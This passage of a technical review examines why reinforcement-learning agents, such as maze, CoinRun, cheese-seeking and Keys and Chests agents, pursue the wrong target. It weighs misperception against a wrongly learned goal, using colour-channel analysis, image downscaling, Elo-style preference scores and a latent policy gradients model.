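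*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) later gave maze agents still more pixels, drawing each square of an 8-by-8 maze at 16 by 16 pixels, about 40 times the area of a square in the original experiment. These agents tended to follow shape more than colour. The extra pixels may not be the reason, because the network, objects and colours were different too, and in the 5-by-5 maze, where shapes were also visible, most agents followed colour.

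### In the picture but too small

An object can still be visible after the image is shrunk and yet be hard for the network to use. Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018), in *Psychlab*, measured this in a psychology laboratory they built inside a three-dimensional game. The agent stands in front of a virtual computer screen and answers by turning to look at something on it. They tested UNREAL, one of the strongest game-playing agents of the time, which received 84-by-84-pixel images.

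One test used the Landolt C, a ring with a gap in it that opticians use to measure eyesight. The agent had to identify which way the gap faced, and the rings got smaller as its answers improved. A person who took the same test on the same 84-by-84 pixel picture could identify the gap in smaller rings than the agent could. The pixels must therefore have contained the gap's position, and the network failed to extract it. Leibo and colleagues suspect that the detail got lost between the network's layers, each of which passes on a coarser version of what it receives. They tested only one person, an expert who also co-wrote the paper, so the size of the difference between person and agent is uncertain.

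They then tested how size affects learning. The agent fixed its gaze on a cross, a letter E appeared in one of two places, and the agent earned a reward for looking at the letter. UNREAL needed less practice to master this task when the letter was large. They propose an explanation that applies to convolutional networks in general. These networks slide the same filters across the whole picture, and training adds up the corrections to each filter from every position. A larger object covers more positions, with a letter twice as wide and twice as high covering four times the area, so each reward can produce a larger correction.

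In another version, two objects appeared at once. Looking at the target earned a reward of 2, looking at the lure earned 1, and either ended the trial. UNREAL usually learned to look at the target when the objects were the same size, but tended to settle on the lure when the lure was larger. Leibo and colleagues think it learned about the larger object first and then got stuck, since an agent that always looks at the lure never receives the better reward.

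This makes it harder to separate misperception from a wrong goal. The agent in the lure task had an unhelpful preference, but it acquired it because one object was easier to learn about than the other. Enlarging the target afterwards might not change its choice. The same may have happened in the original maze, where the gem was the more visible object in the test but the agent had learned only from thin, often missing lines.

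Leibo and colleagues used the finding to improve the agent. The human eye has a small central region, the fovea, that sees much more sharply than the rest. They imitated it by rendering the game at 168 by 168 pixels and then reducing the picture to 84 by 84, keeping most rows and columns near the centre and fewer towards the edges. If $O$ is the original picture and $F$ the reduced one, with positions counted from the centre, then

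$$F(u,v) = O(\sigma(u), \sigma(v)),$$

where $\sigma$ grows faster and faster with distance from the centre. Whatever the agent looks at directly therefore takes up more of its input, without any change to the network. UNREAL did better on all eight laser-tag games on which they tried this, games in which the agent usually centres its gaze on the objects that matter. The change doesn't isolate size, however, because the sharper rendering also added detail that the ordinary picture lacked.

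### The same problem in current models

UNREAL is long out of date, but shrinking still affects today's vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Anthropic's service shrinks large images before passing them to its model Claude, so a car 20 pixels wide in a drone photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels becomes about 6 pixels wide. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) gave seven models an eye test made of random five-character codes. To read the codes half the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed capital letters 4.2 pixels high in an image 1,024 pixels wide and 12 pixels high in an image 8,000 pixels wide.

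Vohra and Xu could check whether shrinking made small letters unreadable, because Claude has two image size limits, and the larger keeps 1.74 times as many pixels along each side of a large image. If shrinking were the only cause, the smallest readable letters should differ in size by the same factor. On the largest images, the factor was 1.73 for one Claude model and 1.78 for another. On images half that width, it was only about 1.55, so shrinking explains most of the loss there but apparently not all.

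These models can answer that the image doesn't show enough detail. Claude and Google's Gemini did so in about half the cases where a detail was lost. In the rest, Gemini was often confidently wrong, while Claude rarely was. The maze agent, however, could only move, and a move made without seeing the line looks the same as any other move.

Often the risk is predictable before running anything. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, calculate how large a target will be on arrival as

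$$S = \frac{m s}{t},$$

where $m$ is the target's width in the original image, $s$ is the factor by which the image shrinks, and $t$ is the width of the patches into which the model divides it. In one architectural drawing, symbols 74 pixels wide shrank to about 13 pixels, or 0.40 of a patch. Depending on the model, the size at which it found half of the targets ranged from under 0.3 to 1.28 patches. For the large mazes, the product $ms$ is $20.5 \times \tfrac{1}{8}$, or about 2.6 pixels for a whole square.

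Shi and colleagues also prove that enlarging a shrunken image adds no information about the target. Enlarging may make the surviving detail easier for a model to use, but it can't restore a line that was lost when the image shrank. Restoring that line requires a new image, either cropped from the original or redrawn at a larger size.

### What to check before interpreting a choice

A target can also disappear from view for only a moment. Before editing a CoinRun agent to blind it to buzzsaws, researchers examined some of the rare levels it failed. In one, a moving enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, so it lost track of the saw and drifted too far to the right. By the time the saw reappeared, the agent could not avoid it. The cause would not have been visible in the first picture of the level alone.

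Before interpreting a choice, an experimenter should inspect the exact array of numbers that enters the network, rather than a video of the game, for each level, and for each frame if anything moves. A simple check is to draw each picture with and without the target, shrink both as the agent's software does, and subtract one from the other. If the two arrays are identical, a network without memory must give every move the same probability for both, so the target cannot have influenced the move. If they differ, the number of changed pixels shows how much of the target remains after shrinking.

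For the gem and the line, this check would sort the runs into the four groups of the table, and only the runs with both objects in the picture would be evidence about whether the agent follows colour or shape. Runs in which the agent reaches neither object need to be counted separately, as Brown and Young did, so that getting lost isn't mistaken for a choice. Some of the objects that remain in the picture will be only a pixel or two in size, and for these it helps to ask a person to tell the line from the gem in the agent's picture. If the person can't, the agent's choice is poor evidence about which shape it prefers. The agent may be unable to tell them apart even when a person can, as UNREAL was with the smallest rings.

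## Recognizing a target by colour channel or by shape

If a line survives the shrinking, the agent's network receives it as numbers in three 64 by 64 arrays, one each for red, green and blue light. Each number runs from 0 (none) to 255 (full). A yellow pixel has full red, full green and no blue, so a network can find a yellow line in the red array, the green array, or the two combined. Ramanauskas and Şimşek compare this to having three eyes, one of which is often enough for the task.

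### Four ways to find a yellow line

A filter in the network's first layer multiplies pixel values by weights, adds up the results and replaces anything negative with zero. For a filter that covers a single pixel, the response is

$$r = \max(0,\; a_R R + a_G G + a_B B + b),$$

where $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the pixel's three values and training sets the weights $a$ and the constant $b$. Take four invented filters. One copies the red value, one copies the green value, one averages the two, and one adds them and subtracts 255, so that it responds only when both are high. On a black background, where all three values are 0, they respond to lines of different colours as follows:

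| Line | $R, G, B$ | Red only | Green only | Average | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 255, 255, 0 | 255 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| Red | 255, 0, 0 | 255 | 0 | 127.5 | 0 |
| Green | 0, 255, 0 | 0 | 255 | 127.5 | 0 |
| Blue | 0, 0, 255 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four filters respond fully to a yellow line. An agent built on any of them could earn full reward in training, so the reward does not favour one over another. Their responses differ only when the line changes colour. A red line on black looks the same as bare floor to an agent that relies on the green-only filter.

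If each agent is offered a red line and a yellow gem, the green-only agent detects only the gem and goes there. The red-only agent detects both objects equally strongly, so it will choose by shape if it has learned anything about shape, and otherwise perhaps by distance. If the line is green instead, these two agents swap roles. A blue line triggers none of the filters, so every agent should take the gem.

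### A hundred agents that differ only in their seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek could test this on a large scale because their redrawn 5-by-5 maze cut the training time for one agent from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. They trained 100 agents for 10 million steps each to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Then they ran every agent on the same 1,000 new levels, each containing a yellow gem and a line of another colour.

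Each agent is plotted as a dot, with height showing how often it reached one object before the other and horizontal position showing the average length of a run. A trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object and an agent moving at random needs 96, so a dot near 4 represents a skilful agent, whichever object it prefers. Agents sometimes touch an object by accident, so a height of 80% counts as a full preference. The average length can be misleading. An agent that solved 60% of levels in 4 steps and got stuck for the full 500 steps in the rest would average about 200 and look worse than random, but this rarely happened.

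Given a choice between the gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem and stayed skilful, while several took each object about half the time. When the line was green, many of the same agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek highlight two agents, named after their seeds. Agent-3016 went for the green line and Agent-3472 for the gem, and both were fully skilful. When the line was blue, all the agents preferred the gem, though some lost part of their skill.

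The four filters predict the blue result, apart from the loss of skill. But the red and green lines gave different results, which they should not have done if the red and green channels were equally useful. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the backgrounds caused the difference. The game draws its mazes over nine textures that are not evenly balanced between the three colours, so a yellow line may stand out more in one channel than in another. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the red and green results became much more alike. Grey backgrounds also removed the difference, though the agents lost more skill there. The textures seem to have led more agents to learn through green than through red, although the researchers inferred this from the agents' choices and did not check which channels the networks used.

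When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green line on a black background, they split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned through both channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then tested whether this choice predicts the original one, between the yellow gem and the red line. An agent that relies on green should prefer the green line and the yellow gem to the red line, because it can't detect the red line in either test. A regression of the preference for the gem on the preference for the green line gave an $R^2$ of 0.56, meaning that a straight line through the 100 dots accounts for 56% of the variation between agents in their preference for the gem.

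That relationship is fairly strong, but the researchers had expected a stronger one. Chance in the test levels can't explain much of the shortfall, because a proportion measured over 1,000 levels has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Some of it may come from fitting a straight line to preferences that only range from about 20% to 80%. The rest presumably reflects real differences between the agents, most likely in how they respond to shape.

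### What the channels leave unexplained

Shape must matter to at least some of these agents. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so their difference in colour disappears there. An agent that relied on that channel and chose by brightness alone would have no reason to prefer the line, yet many agents did prefer it.

Agent-8894, which was trained on a yellow line on a black background, is the clearest case. It preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. Colour alone can't produce this order, because any of the four filters would respond to the gem at least as strongly as to either line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent learned the shape and also has a weaker preference for green.

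The behaviour of agents trained on a red line is harder to explain. Against a black background, a red line appears only in the red channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected every agent to learn to detect it through that channel. They then expected the agents to choose the line when offered a yellow line and a red gem. Instead, the 100 agents split roughly evenly between the two, and the researchers say they don't know why.

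One possible cause is that training never corrected some of the weights. Training changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. A red line on black has only zeros in the green and blue channels, so its pixels never alter the weights on those channels. These weights stay near their random starting values, except where the walls or the mouse that represents the player cause corrections. A yellow line will therefore trigger a red-line filter more strongly than a red line does if the filter's green weight happens to be positive, and less strongly if it is negative. Different seeds would then produce agents with opposite preferences. This would also help explain why Agent-1983, which trained on a red line, pursued a blue line over a green one. The idea could be tested on the published agents, since those that take the yellow line over the red gem should also tend to take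 a yellow line over a red line.

Some red-trained agents avoided lines of other colours. Given a red line and a green or blue one, they reached the red line first in more than 80% of runs, so they touched the other line less often than they would touch an invisible object by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that such an agent may perceive the other line as a wall. If so, its apparent dislike of the line would come from mistaking what the line is.

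To look for rarer behaviour, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line on black, which shows up in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. They found about ten outliers:

- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line to a yellow one. The two lines differ only in blue, which these agents apparently ignored.
- Agent-2875 did worse than random when both lines used a single channel, and strongly preferred purple lines.
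- Agent-9510 lost much of its skill when two white lines appeared at once.
- Agent-439 was the only skilful agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

Agent-439's choice is what one would expect if it relied on blue, because a yellow line contains no blue. Agent-410 strongly preferred blue lines, so it should have made the same choice, but it did not do so while keeping its skill. Perhaps it was also more sensitive to shape.

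A search through more than 5,000 preferences was bound to turn up some oddities. One agent seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but by margins so small that the researchers attributed the pattern to chance. Chance does not explain a strong preference over 1,000 levels. How often agents with such a preference arise is much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

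Agents can also reach a target quickly without recognizing it. In mazes where both objects were invisible, some agents still reached one in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement. They must have had some way of searching that didn't depend on seeing the target.

### Scoring an agent's preferences

Brown and Young varied the target instead of the seed. They used 12 objects, each a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue, and trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red and black objects, which produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108. For testing, they added green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This gave 24 objects and 276 pairs, and every agent played 100 mazes with each pair.

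They first asked whether an agent's choices were consistent enough to summarize with one score per object. They used the Elo system from chess, in which the probability of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 200 points, for example, means a probability of 76%. The researchers also treated reaching neither object within 200 steps as a competitor, with its score set to zero. For each agent, they calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object 89.73% of the time, excluding pairs where the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. This figure is an average over about 300 agents, because it includes others that trained with a second, worthless object in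 the maze. Training never required an agent to rank unfamiliar objects, so this degree of consistency in their preferences is a real finding.

Among the 108 agents, shape generally influenced preferences more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence. The walls are also black, so it does little to distinguish a target.

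Training on one feature could also change how an agent treated another, which Brown and Young call feature confusion. To predict such effects, they built a model called *latent policy gradients*. It gives each colour and shape a value, adds the two to get an object's value, and simulates how training would change the colour and shape values to earn more reward. The model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all the agents, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million weights.

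Most of those numbers go into a matrix that describes how similar the features are as far as learning is concerned. Here is a part of it, rounded:

| | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.52 | −0.48 | −0.41 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Blue | −0.48 | 4.84 | −0.13 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Cross | −0.41 | −0.13 | 8.88 | −0.79 | −0.88 |
| Diamond | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.79 | 3.50 | 1.28 |
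| Circle | 0.33 | 0.52 | −0.88 | 1.28 | 2.77 |

The numbers on the diagonal measure how much value each feature gains when it belongs to the target. Cross gains by far the most. Ring and plus, at about 6.1, also gain more than any colour, but diamond gains less than red and blue. The other numbers measure how training on one feature changes the value of another. For example, training on diamonds makes circles more attractive and crosses less attractive.

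If $M$ is this matrix, $g$ the target and $x$ some other object, the value of $x$ after training on $g$, as a fraction of the target's own value, is

$$\frac{x^\top M g}{g^\top M g}.$$

This assumes that all values start at zero and that the simulated training runs until they settle. The calculation adds the four entries that pair a feature of $x$ with a feature of $g$, then divides by the same sum for the target paired with itself. After an agent trains on a red cross, the sum for a blue cross is $-0.48 - 0.13 - 0.41 + 8.88$, or about 7.9. The sum for the red cross is about 12.6, so the blue cross has 0.63 of its value. A red diamond has 0.29, so an agent that follows these values will choose the blue cross over the red diamond.

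The same arithmetic shows why the order of training can matter. A second round of training raises the new target's value only until it reaches the full level. If the new target is red and the agent already values red, there is less left to learn about the new shape. Working through the matrix for three agents gives these values, again with 1 as the full value of a trained target:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
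|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Brown and Young saw all of these effects in their real agents. Compared with an agent trained only on red crosses, one trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued red more and crosses much less. Values from the first round also persisted after the second, so an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds. In the table's third row, a red diamond is worth $0.75 + 0.42 = 1.17$, more than the red cross that the agent trained on last.

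Given only an agent's training history, the model predicted which object was chosen more often in about 88% of clear-cut pairs, or 79% when the calculation ignored runs that reached neither object. Its error, measured as the average divergence from the agents' actual choices, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. Removing the spillover between features raised the error to 0.177. Ignoring the order of training raised it only to 0.153, so the order effects are real but account for little of the variation.

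### Why one study found colour and the other shape

Brown and Young attribute the strength of shape to the type of network, citing two older studies that found a preference for shape in convolutional networks. Neither study shows that such networks prefer shape regardless of what they are trained on. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One network matched new objects by shape rather than colour 68% of the time on photographs from a psychology laboratory and 97% of the time on pictures from the web. But ImageNet's categories depend far more on shape than on colour. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, trained their networks to name objects by shape. When they used colour names instead, the networks acquired a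 preference for colour from just six pictures, whereas a comparable preference for shape took 48. Feinman and Lake point out that one pixel can be enough to identify a colour, while a shape requires many.

In other experiments from those years, shape and colour predicted the label equally well, and the networks relied on colour. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained image classifiers on 64-by-64-pixel pictures of coloured shapes on black backgrounds. In training, each label went with one colour, one shape and one size, so any of these was enough to identify the label. They then mixed the features to see which one the networks had followed. Three quite different types of network all followed colour almost perfectly. The researchers attribute this to colour taking less information to describe, and to many more settings of a network's weights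 producing a simple rule than a complicated one.

Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, found the same in an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent was placed in a simulated room with two objects and given a one-word instruction. It learned eight colour words, eight shape words and a nonsense word that always went with one kind of object, such as a black pencil. When it then had to apply the nonsense word to either a blue pencil or a black fork, it tended to choose the fork, which matched the original object's colour. It clearly preferred shape only after training on 20 shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour is easier because the agent receives it directly in the pixel values. They attribute the shape preference of ImageNet networks to the training pictures rather than to the architecture.

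So the type of network is probably not enough to explain why Brown and Young's agents favoured shape. The way their mazes were drawn may also have contributed. In the maze with yellow lines on black, changing a line's colour can erase it from the channel that an agent uses. In Brown and Young's mazes, black objects are visible against the floor. If that floor is bright in all three channels, a red, a blue and a black cross all appear as the same dark cross in the green channel. A network that used the green channel would then recognize the cross in any of these colours without having learned anything sophisticated about shape.

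The similarity matrix fits this idea. Black has positive entries with red, green and blue, between 0.49 and 0.69, while those three have negative entries with one another. On a bright floor, a black object and a red object would both be dark in two channels, while a red object and a blue object would both be dark in only one. This evidence is suggestive at best, because spillover between colours could have other causes.

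Another difference between the two set-ups is that Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of targets. They argue that the many combinations of colours and shapes make up for this, which is reasonable for averages over all agents but not for comparing two agents. The agent that preferred red to diamonds might have had a different preference with another seed. Ritter and colleagues had already found that networks identical except for their seed, with nearly equal accuracy, varied greatly in how strongly they preferred shape. It would help to train agents with many seeds on yellow versions of Brown and Young's shapes and test them on red and green versions, running the whole experiment once on a black floor and once on a white one.

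### A liking for yellow, or a detector that responds to yellow

Results from the 100 agents trained on textured backgrounds give some reason to doubt that agents choose the yellow gem over the red line because they like yellow. Most of these agents strongly preferred the gem to the red line, and only a few had no preference, but many preferred the green line to the gem. Some almost certainly had both preferences, ranking the green line first, the yellow gem second and the red line last. If they liked yellow for its own sake, they would have chosen the gem over the green line.

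An agent that looked for lines, but saw them mainly through the green channel, would choose in this order. When the line was green, it would see both the line and the gem, and take the line. When the line was red, it would see little except the gem, though on a textured background the line may leave a faint dark mark where it covers some green. If the designer wanted the agent to collect lines, its goal would be roughly right but its vision would be defective, and its preference for yellow would be a side effect.

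Other agents may have been different. One that took the gem over both the red line and the green line could be using a filter that needs both the red and green channels, and it would be fair to describe it as preferring yellow. But we couldn't tell from that description whether the agent recognized the red line and passed it by or never detected it.

Making the target easier to recognize doesn't help distinguish misperception from a wrong goal here. An experimenter can enlarge a moved coin without changing what it is or where it is. But for an agent that depends on green, the obvious way to make a red line visible is to add green light, which turns the line yellow. If the agent then goes to the line, the added green may have made it visible or supplied what the agent was seeking. Brightening the red does nothing, because the agent's filter doesn't respond to red. It would help to measure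 whether the network responds to the red line at all. A simple first step is to plot the first-layer filters, as Feinman and Lake did. The red, green and blue parts looked identical in their shape-trained network but differed in their colour-trained one. The same plot for the maze agents would show whether those that choose as if they relied on green have weak red weights.

Consistent choices can't settle the matter either. Suppose an agent wants only one thing, the target it trained on, and has a detector that responds to every object more or less strongly. Call the response to object A $r_A$. The agent usually heads for whatever triggers the stronger response, with some randomness:

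$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose the responses are 0.9 for a yellow line, 0.6 for a yellow gem and 0.2 for a red line, with $k = 5$. The agent then chooses the yellow line over the gem 82% of the time, the gem over the red line 88%, and the yellow line over the red line 97%. Suppose a second agent recognizes all three objects perfectly and values them at 4.5, 3 and 1. If its choices depend on differences in value in the same way, it will choose with exactly the same probabilities. Both agents fit the Elo formula perfectly, with scores of about 782, 521 and 174, and no number of further choices between pairs of these objects would distinguish them.

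High accuracy in predicting held-out choices shows that the agents rank objects consistently, but not whether they rank them by how much they want them or by how closely they resemble the target. The latent policy gradients model has the same ambiguity. Brown and Young call the numbers it predicts values, yet the formula for an agent's first round of training sets a new object's value by its similarity to the target. The same formula would also describe a detector that responds more weakly the less an object looks like what it learned to detect.

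Some of the spillover looks more like mistaken recognition than preference. The largest positive entry in the matrix between two different features is for circle and diamond, and the hollow diamond's largest entry with any other feature is with the ring. Both pairs are easy to mix up in a drawing 16 pixels wide. No agent encountered a circle in training, so none was rewarded for going to one. An agent trained on diamonds that heads for a circle may be responding to it as a poor example of a diamond.

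## When the coin, the cheese or the number of keys changes

The coin in CoinRun keeps its colour and shape when it moves, so dependence on one colour channel can't explain why agents run past it. Only its surroundings and its distance from the end of the level change. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and counted capability failures, where the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end, and misses, where it passes the coin and reaches the end.

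The team counted capability failures on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, but counted misses on the test levels, where the coin is in a random place. An agent that dies on a test level before it reaches the coin therefore appears in neither count.

Running right also collects a lot of coins by accident, because many lie on the way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) at the company Aligned AI repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. The agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that ignored the picture and switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right collected it in 55.50%. Langosco's team used a different baseline, so their rates are not comparable with these.

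### A coin that the agent cannot see

To allow for such accidents, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it acted as though the coin were invisible. Their agent missed visible coins somewhat less often than this baseline, even though it had only encountered coins at the end of a level. The most obvious explanation is that the coin attracts the agent slightly.

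Misses can also fall without the agent pursuing the coin. A run counts as a miss only if the agent reaches the end, so if the unfamiliar sight of a coin in the middle of a level made the agent hesitate and die more often, misses would fall even if the agent didn't collect any more coins. The coin might also change how the agent moves without attracting it. For example, an agent that jumps more when a coin is on the screen will pass through more of the screen and hit more coins.

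A baseline can also mislead if it comes from a less skilful player. The gap of 3.63 percentage points that Armstrong and colleagues found is too large to be chance, since its standard error over 50,000 levels is about 0.3 points. But their crude policy runs into monsters and lava that the trained agent avoids, and an agent that survives longer passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think this could account for the whole gap.

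The cleanest comparison is to test the same trained agent with the coin visible and with it invisible, changing nothing else. Shah and colleagues did this in their own replication, using ten agents with different random seeds and 1,000 evaluation runs. The agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. Average reward in this game measures coins collected, so extra deaths can't improve it. Shah's team concluded that the agents got their coins by bumping into them on the way to the end of the level.

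The two results could both be right. Perhaps the visible coin turned some misses in the first experiment into deaths, which would not have counted as an improvement in the second. Or the agents may have differed, because Shah and colleagues used another training algorithm and a network with a memory. Either way, the evidence that the coin attracts these agents is weak. But even if it doesn't attract them, we still wouldn't know whether they fail to perceive the coin or don't have it as a goal, because making the coin visible wouldn't help in either case.

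Armstrong and colleagues also show a level in which the agent has reached the right-hand wall and keeps jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind it. On the companion page of Shah and colleagues, agents that miss the coin likewise run to the end and stay there until time runs out, with no reward. Turning back can't delay an agent that has already reached the end, so these scenes are evidence against the idea that it wants the coin, but too weakly to make a detour. The agent may still be failing to recognize the coin, because in training the coin always came into view from the right, so both seeing a coin on the left and going left to reach it are unfamiliar.

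Another agent, the published CoinRun agent studied in *Understanding RL Vision*, behaved the same way. When jbkjr and Langosco put it into levels with moved coins, it ran right unless it hit the coin by accident. Jacob Hilton, one of the researchers behind that agent, commented on their post that it had trained on an older version of the game, which has grey squares in the top left of the picture. The agent therefore faced a changed picture as well as a moved coin, which makes it a poor test of the coin's position alone.

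### A wall that the agent can run through

Langosco and colleagues made the tall wall at the end of the level permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply running right. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. Their agent reached the wall 114 times and ran on through it every time, even though the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. With 95% confidence, the true rate of stopping is below about 3%.

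"Moving right" therefore describes the agent's behaviour better than "reaching the wall". This behaviour doesn't show whether the agent recognized the coin, since it could run through the wall in the same way with or without a working coin detector.

The test does make one kind of misperception less likely. An agent that wanted coins, could not see one, and had some representation of where coins used to be should have stopped beside the wall and searched. But an agent with no memory could want coins in a cruder way, by approaching any coin it recognizes and otherwise running right. That habit would also take it through the wall, because touching the coin ended the level in training, so the agent never learned to stop there.

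### Two per cent of the levels

Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often when it was placed at random in 2% of the training levels, and less often still when it was placed at random in more of them. In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi read its chart as showing that randomizing the coin in 2% of levels cut misses to about a third. adamShimi also noticed that capability failures became more frequent, and guessed that the agents had learned that running right was not enough before they were skilful enough to do anything harder.

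Randomizing so few levels had a surprisingly large effect. If an agent that runs to the right gets 59% of randomly placed coins, as in the Aligned AI test, and 2% of levels are randomized, it loses only $0.02 \times 0.41$, or 0.8%, of the reward available in training. But if a normal level lasts 50 steps, and a missed coin leaves the agent at the wall until the 1,000-step limit that Armstrong and colleagues describe, levels with missed coins would fill about 14% of all training steps. Training may therefore put much more pressure on the agent to change than one would expect from randomizing 2% of levels.

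This pressure affects both how the agent recognises the coin and how it chooses its moves. When the agent first bumps into a coin in the middle of a level, the reward leads the algorithm to adjust every layer of the network. Early layers may start to respond more strongly to a coin on open ground, and later layers may start to turn that response into steps towards the coin.

The earlier model, with recognition $d$ and longest detour $w$, shows why this repair can't identify the fault. Training that raises $d \times w$ changes each factor in proportion to its effect:

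$$\frac{\partial (dw)}{\partial d} = w, \qquad \frac{\partial (dw)}{\partial w} = d.$$

In a blind agent with $d = 0$ and $w = 20$, training raises $d$, because raising $w$ does nothing. In an indifferent agent with $d = 0.9$ and $w = 0$, it raises $w$ instead, because raising $d$ does nothing. Both agents end up collecting coins. The network has no separate parameters for $d$ and $w$, but levels that reward the agent for going to a coin in a new place will still correct whichever weights prevent it from going there.

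Shah and colleagues tried a different repair, placing every training coin 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along the level. Agents trained this way collected coins anywhere in the test levels, including the first 80%, where they had never seen one. Evidently, a few positions away from the wall were enough for them to recognize coins in general, which makes it less plausible that a network of this type must see a coin in each new place before it can recognize one there. An agent that has only seen coins beside a wall may still need the wall to recognize them.

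### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese in a maze game. The cheese was in the upper right corner of every training maze. When they put it somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. As with the coin, the agent may have failed to perceive the cheese, or it may have learned to seek the corner instead.

In a follow-up experiment, the team trained more agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, and enlarged this region from size 1 to size 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was by then an unreliable guide to the cheese's position.

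With a region of one square, the mouse can find the cheese without seeing it. If the size is the number of squares along each side, a region of size 2 has at most four squares, and the mouse can check them all. A region of size 10 has up to 100 squares, and searching it blindly would waste many steps. An agent that learns to do well in such mazes has probably learned to recognize cheese in many surroundings. If it still goes to the corner when the cheese is far away, a general inability to recognize cheese is no longer a good explanation.

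The agent may still have been unable to see the cheese in some mazes. The maze fills the agent's picture, so moving the cheese in the maze also moves it in the picture. The layers after the convolutional ones have separate weights for each position, so what they learned about cheese near the corner may not carry over to the opposite side. Some cheese may also have disappeared when the game shrank the picture, as some of the gems did.

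### More keys than the agent needs

Misperception is a less plausible explanation in Keys and Chests. The agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest. It earns a reward for every chest it opens and nothing for picking up keys. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The keys and chests looked the same in both.

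In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. adamShimi suggested "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". Both descriptions fit the training mazes, where keys were scarce and every one was worth picking up.

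The agent must have recognized chests, because opening them was its only source of reward in training and it still opened some in the test. It must also have recognized keys, since it went to them, but it gave them too much priority.

How serious this mistake is depends on how much the detours reduce the agent's reward. With the discount of 0.999, opening a chest 50 steps late lowers its value by about 5%, so even the right mazes would have given the agent only a mild incentive to stop collecting keys. But average reward was also much lower in the test than in training. One reason may be that the agent sometimes spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the picture.

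That last error is perceptual. The agent mistook a picture of a key it already had for a key in the maze. This differs from the failure suspected in CoinRun because the agent recognized too many things as keys rather than too few. An agent that had not learned to seek keys would not have chased the icons.

One could still argue that the agent's only goal was to open chests and that it misjudged how many keys it needed. To know when to stop collecting keys, it would have to compare the number it held with the number of chests left, which training with scarce keys never required. We can't rule out this false belief from the agent's route, but the failure would then be in counting or planning, not in recognizing the target.

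A task from Shah and colleagues uses no drawings. On a grid of 14 by 14 squares, an agent collects apples for a reward of 1 each and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Each shield destroys one monster and is then gone. The agent receives a separate layer of zeros and ones for each kind of thing on the grid, together with the number of shields it holds, so it has no colours or shapes to confuse.

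Shah and colleagues trained one agent on runs of 25 steps, in which monsters were usually still around, and then let it play for 200 steps. It kept collecting large numbers of shields after the last monster had gone, whereas an agent trained on runs of 100 steps switched almost entirely to apples at that point. The monster layer of the first agent's input was empty by then, which showed unambiguously that no monsters were left, but the agent had little experience of what shields are worth when that layer is empty.

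### Mazes with a separate input for each object

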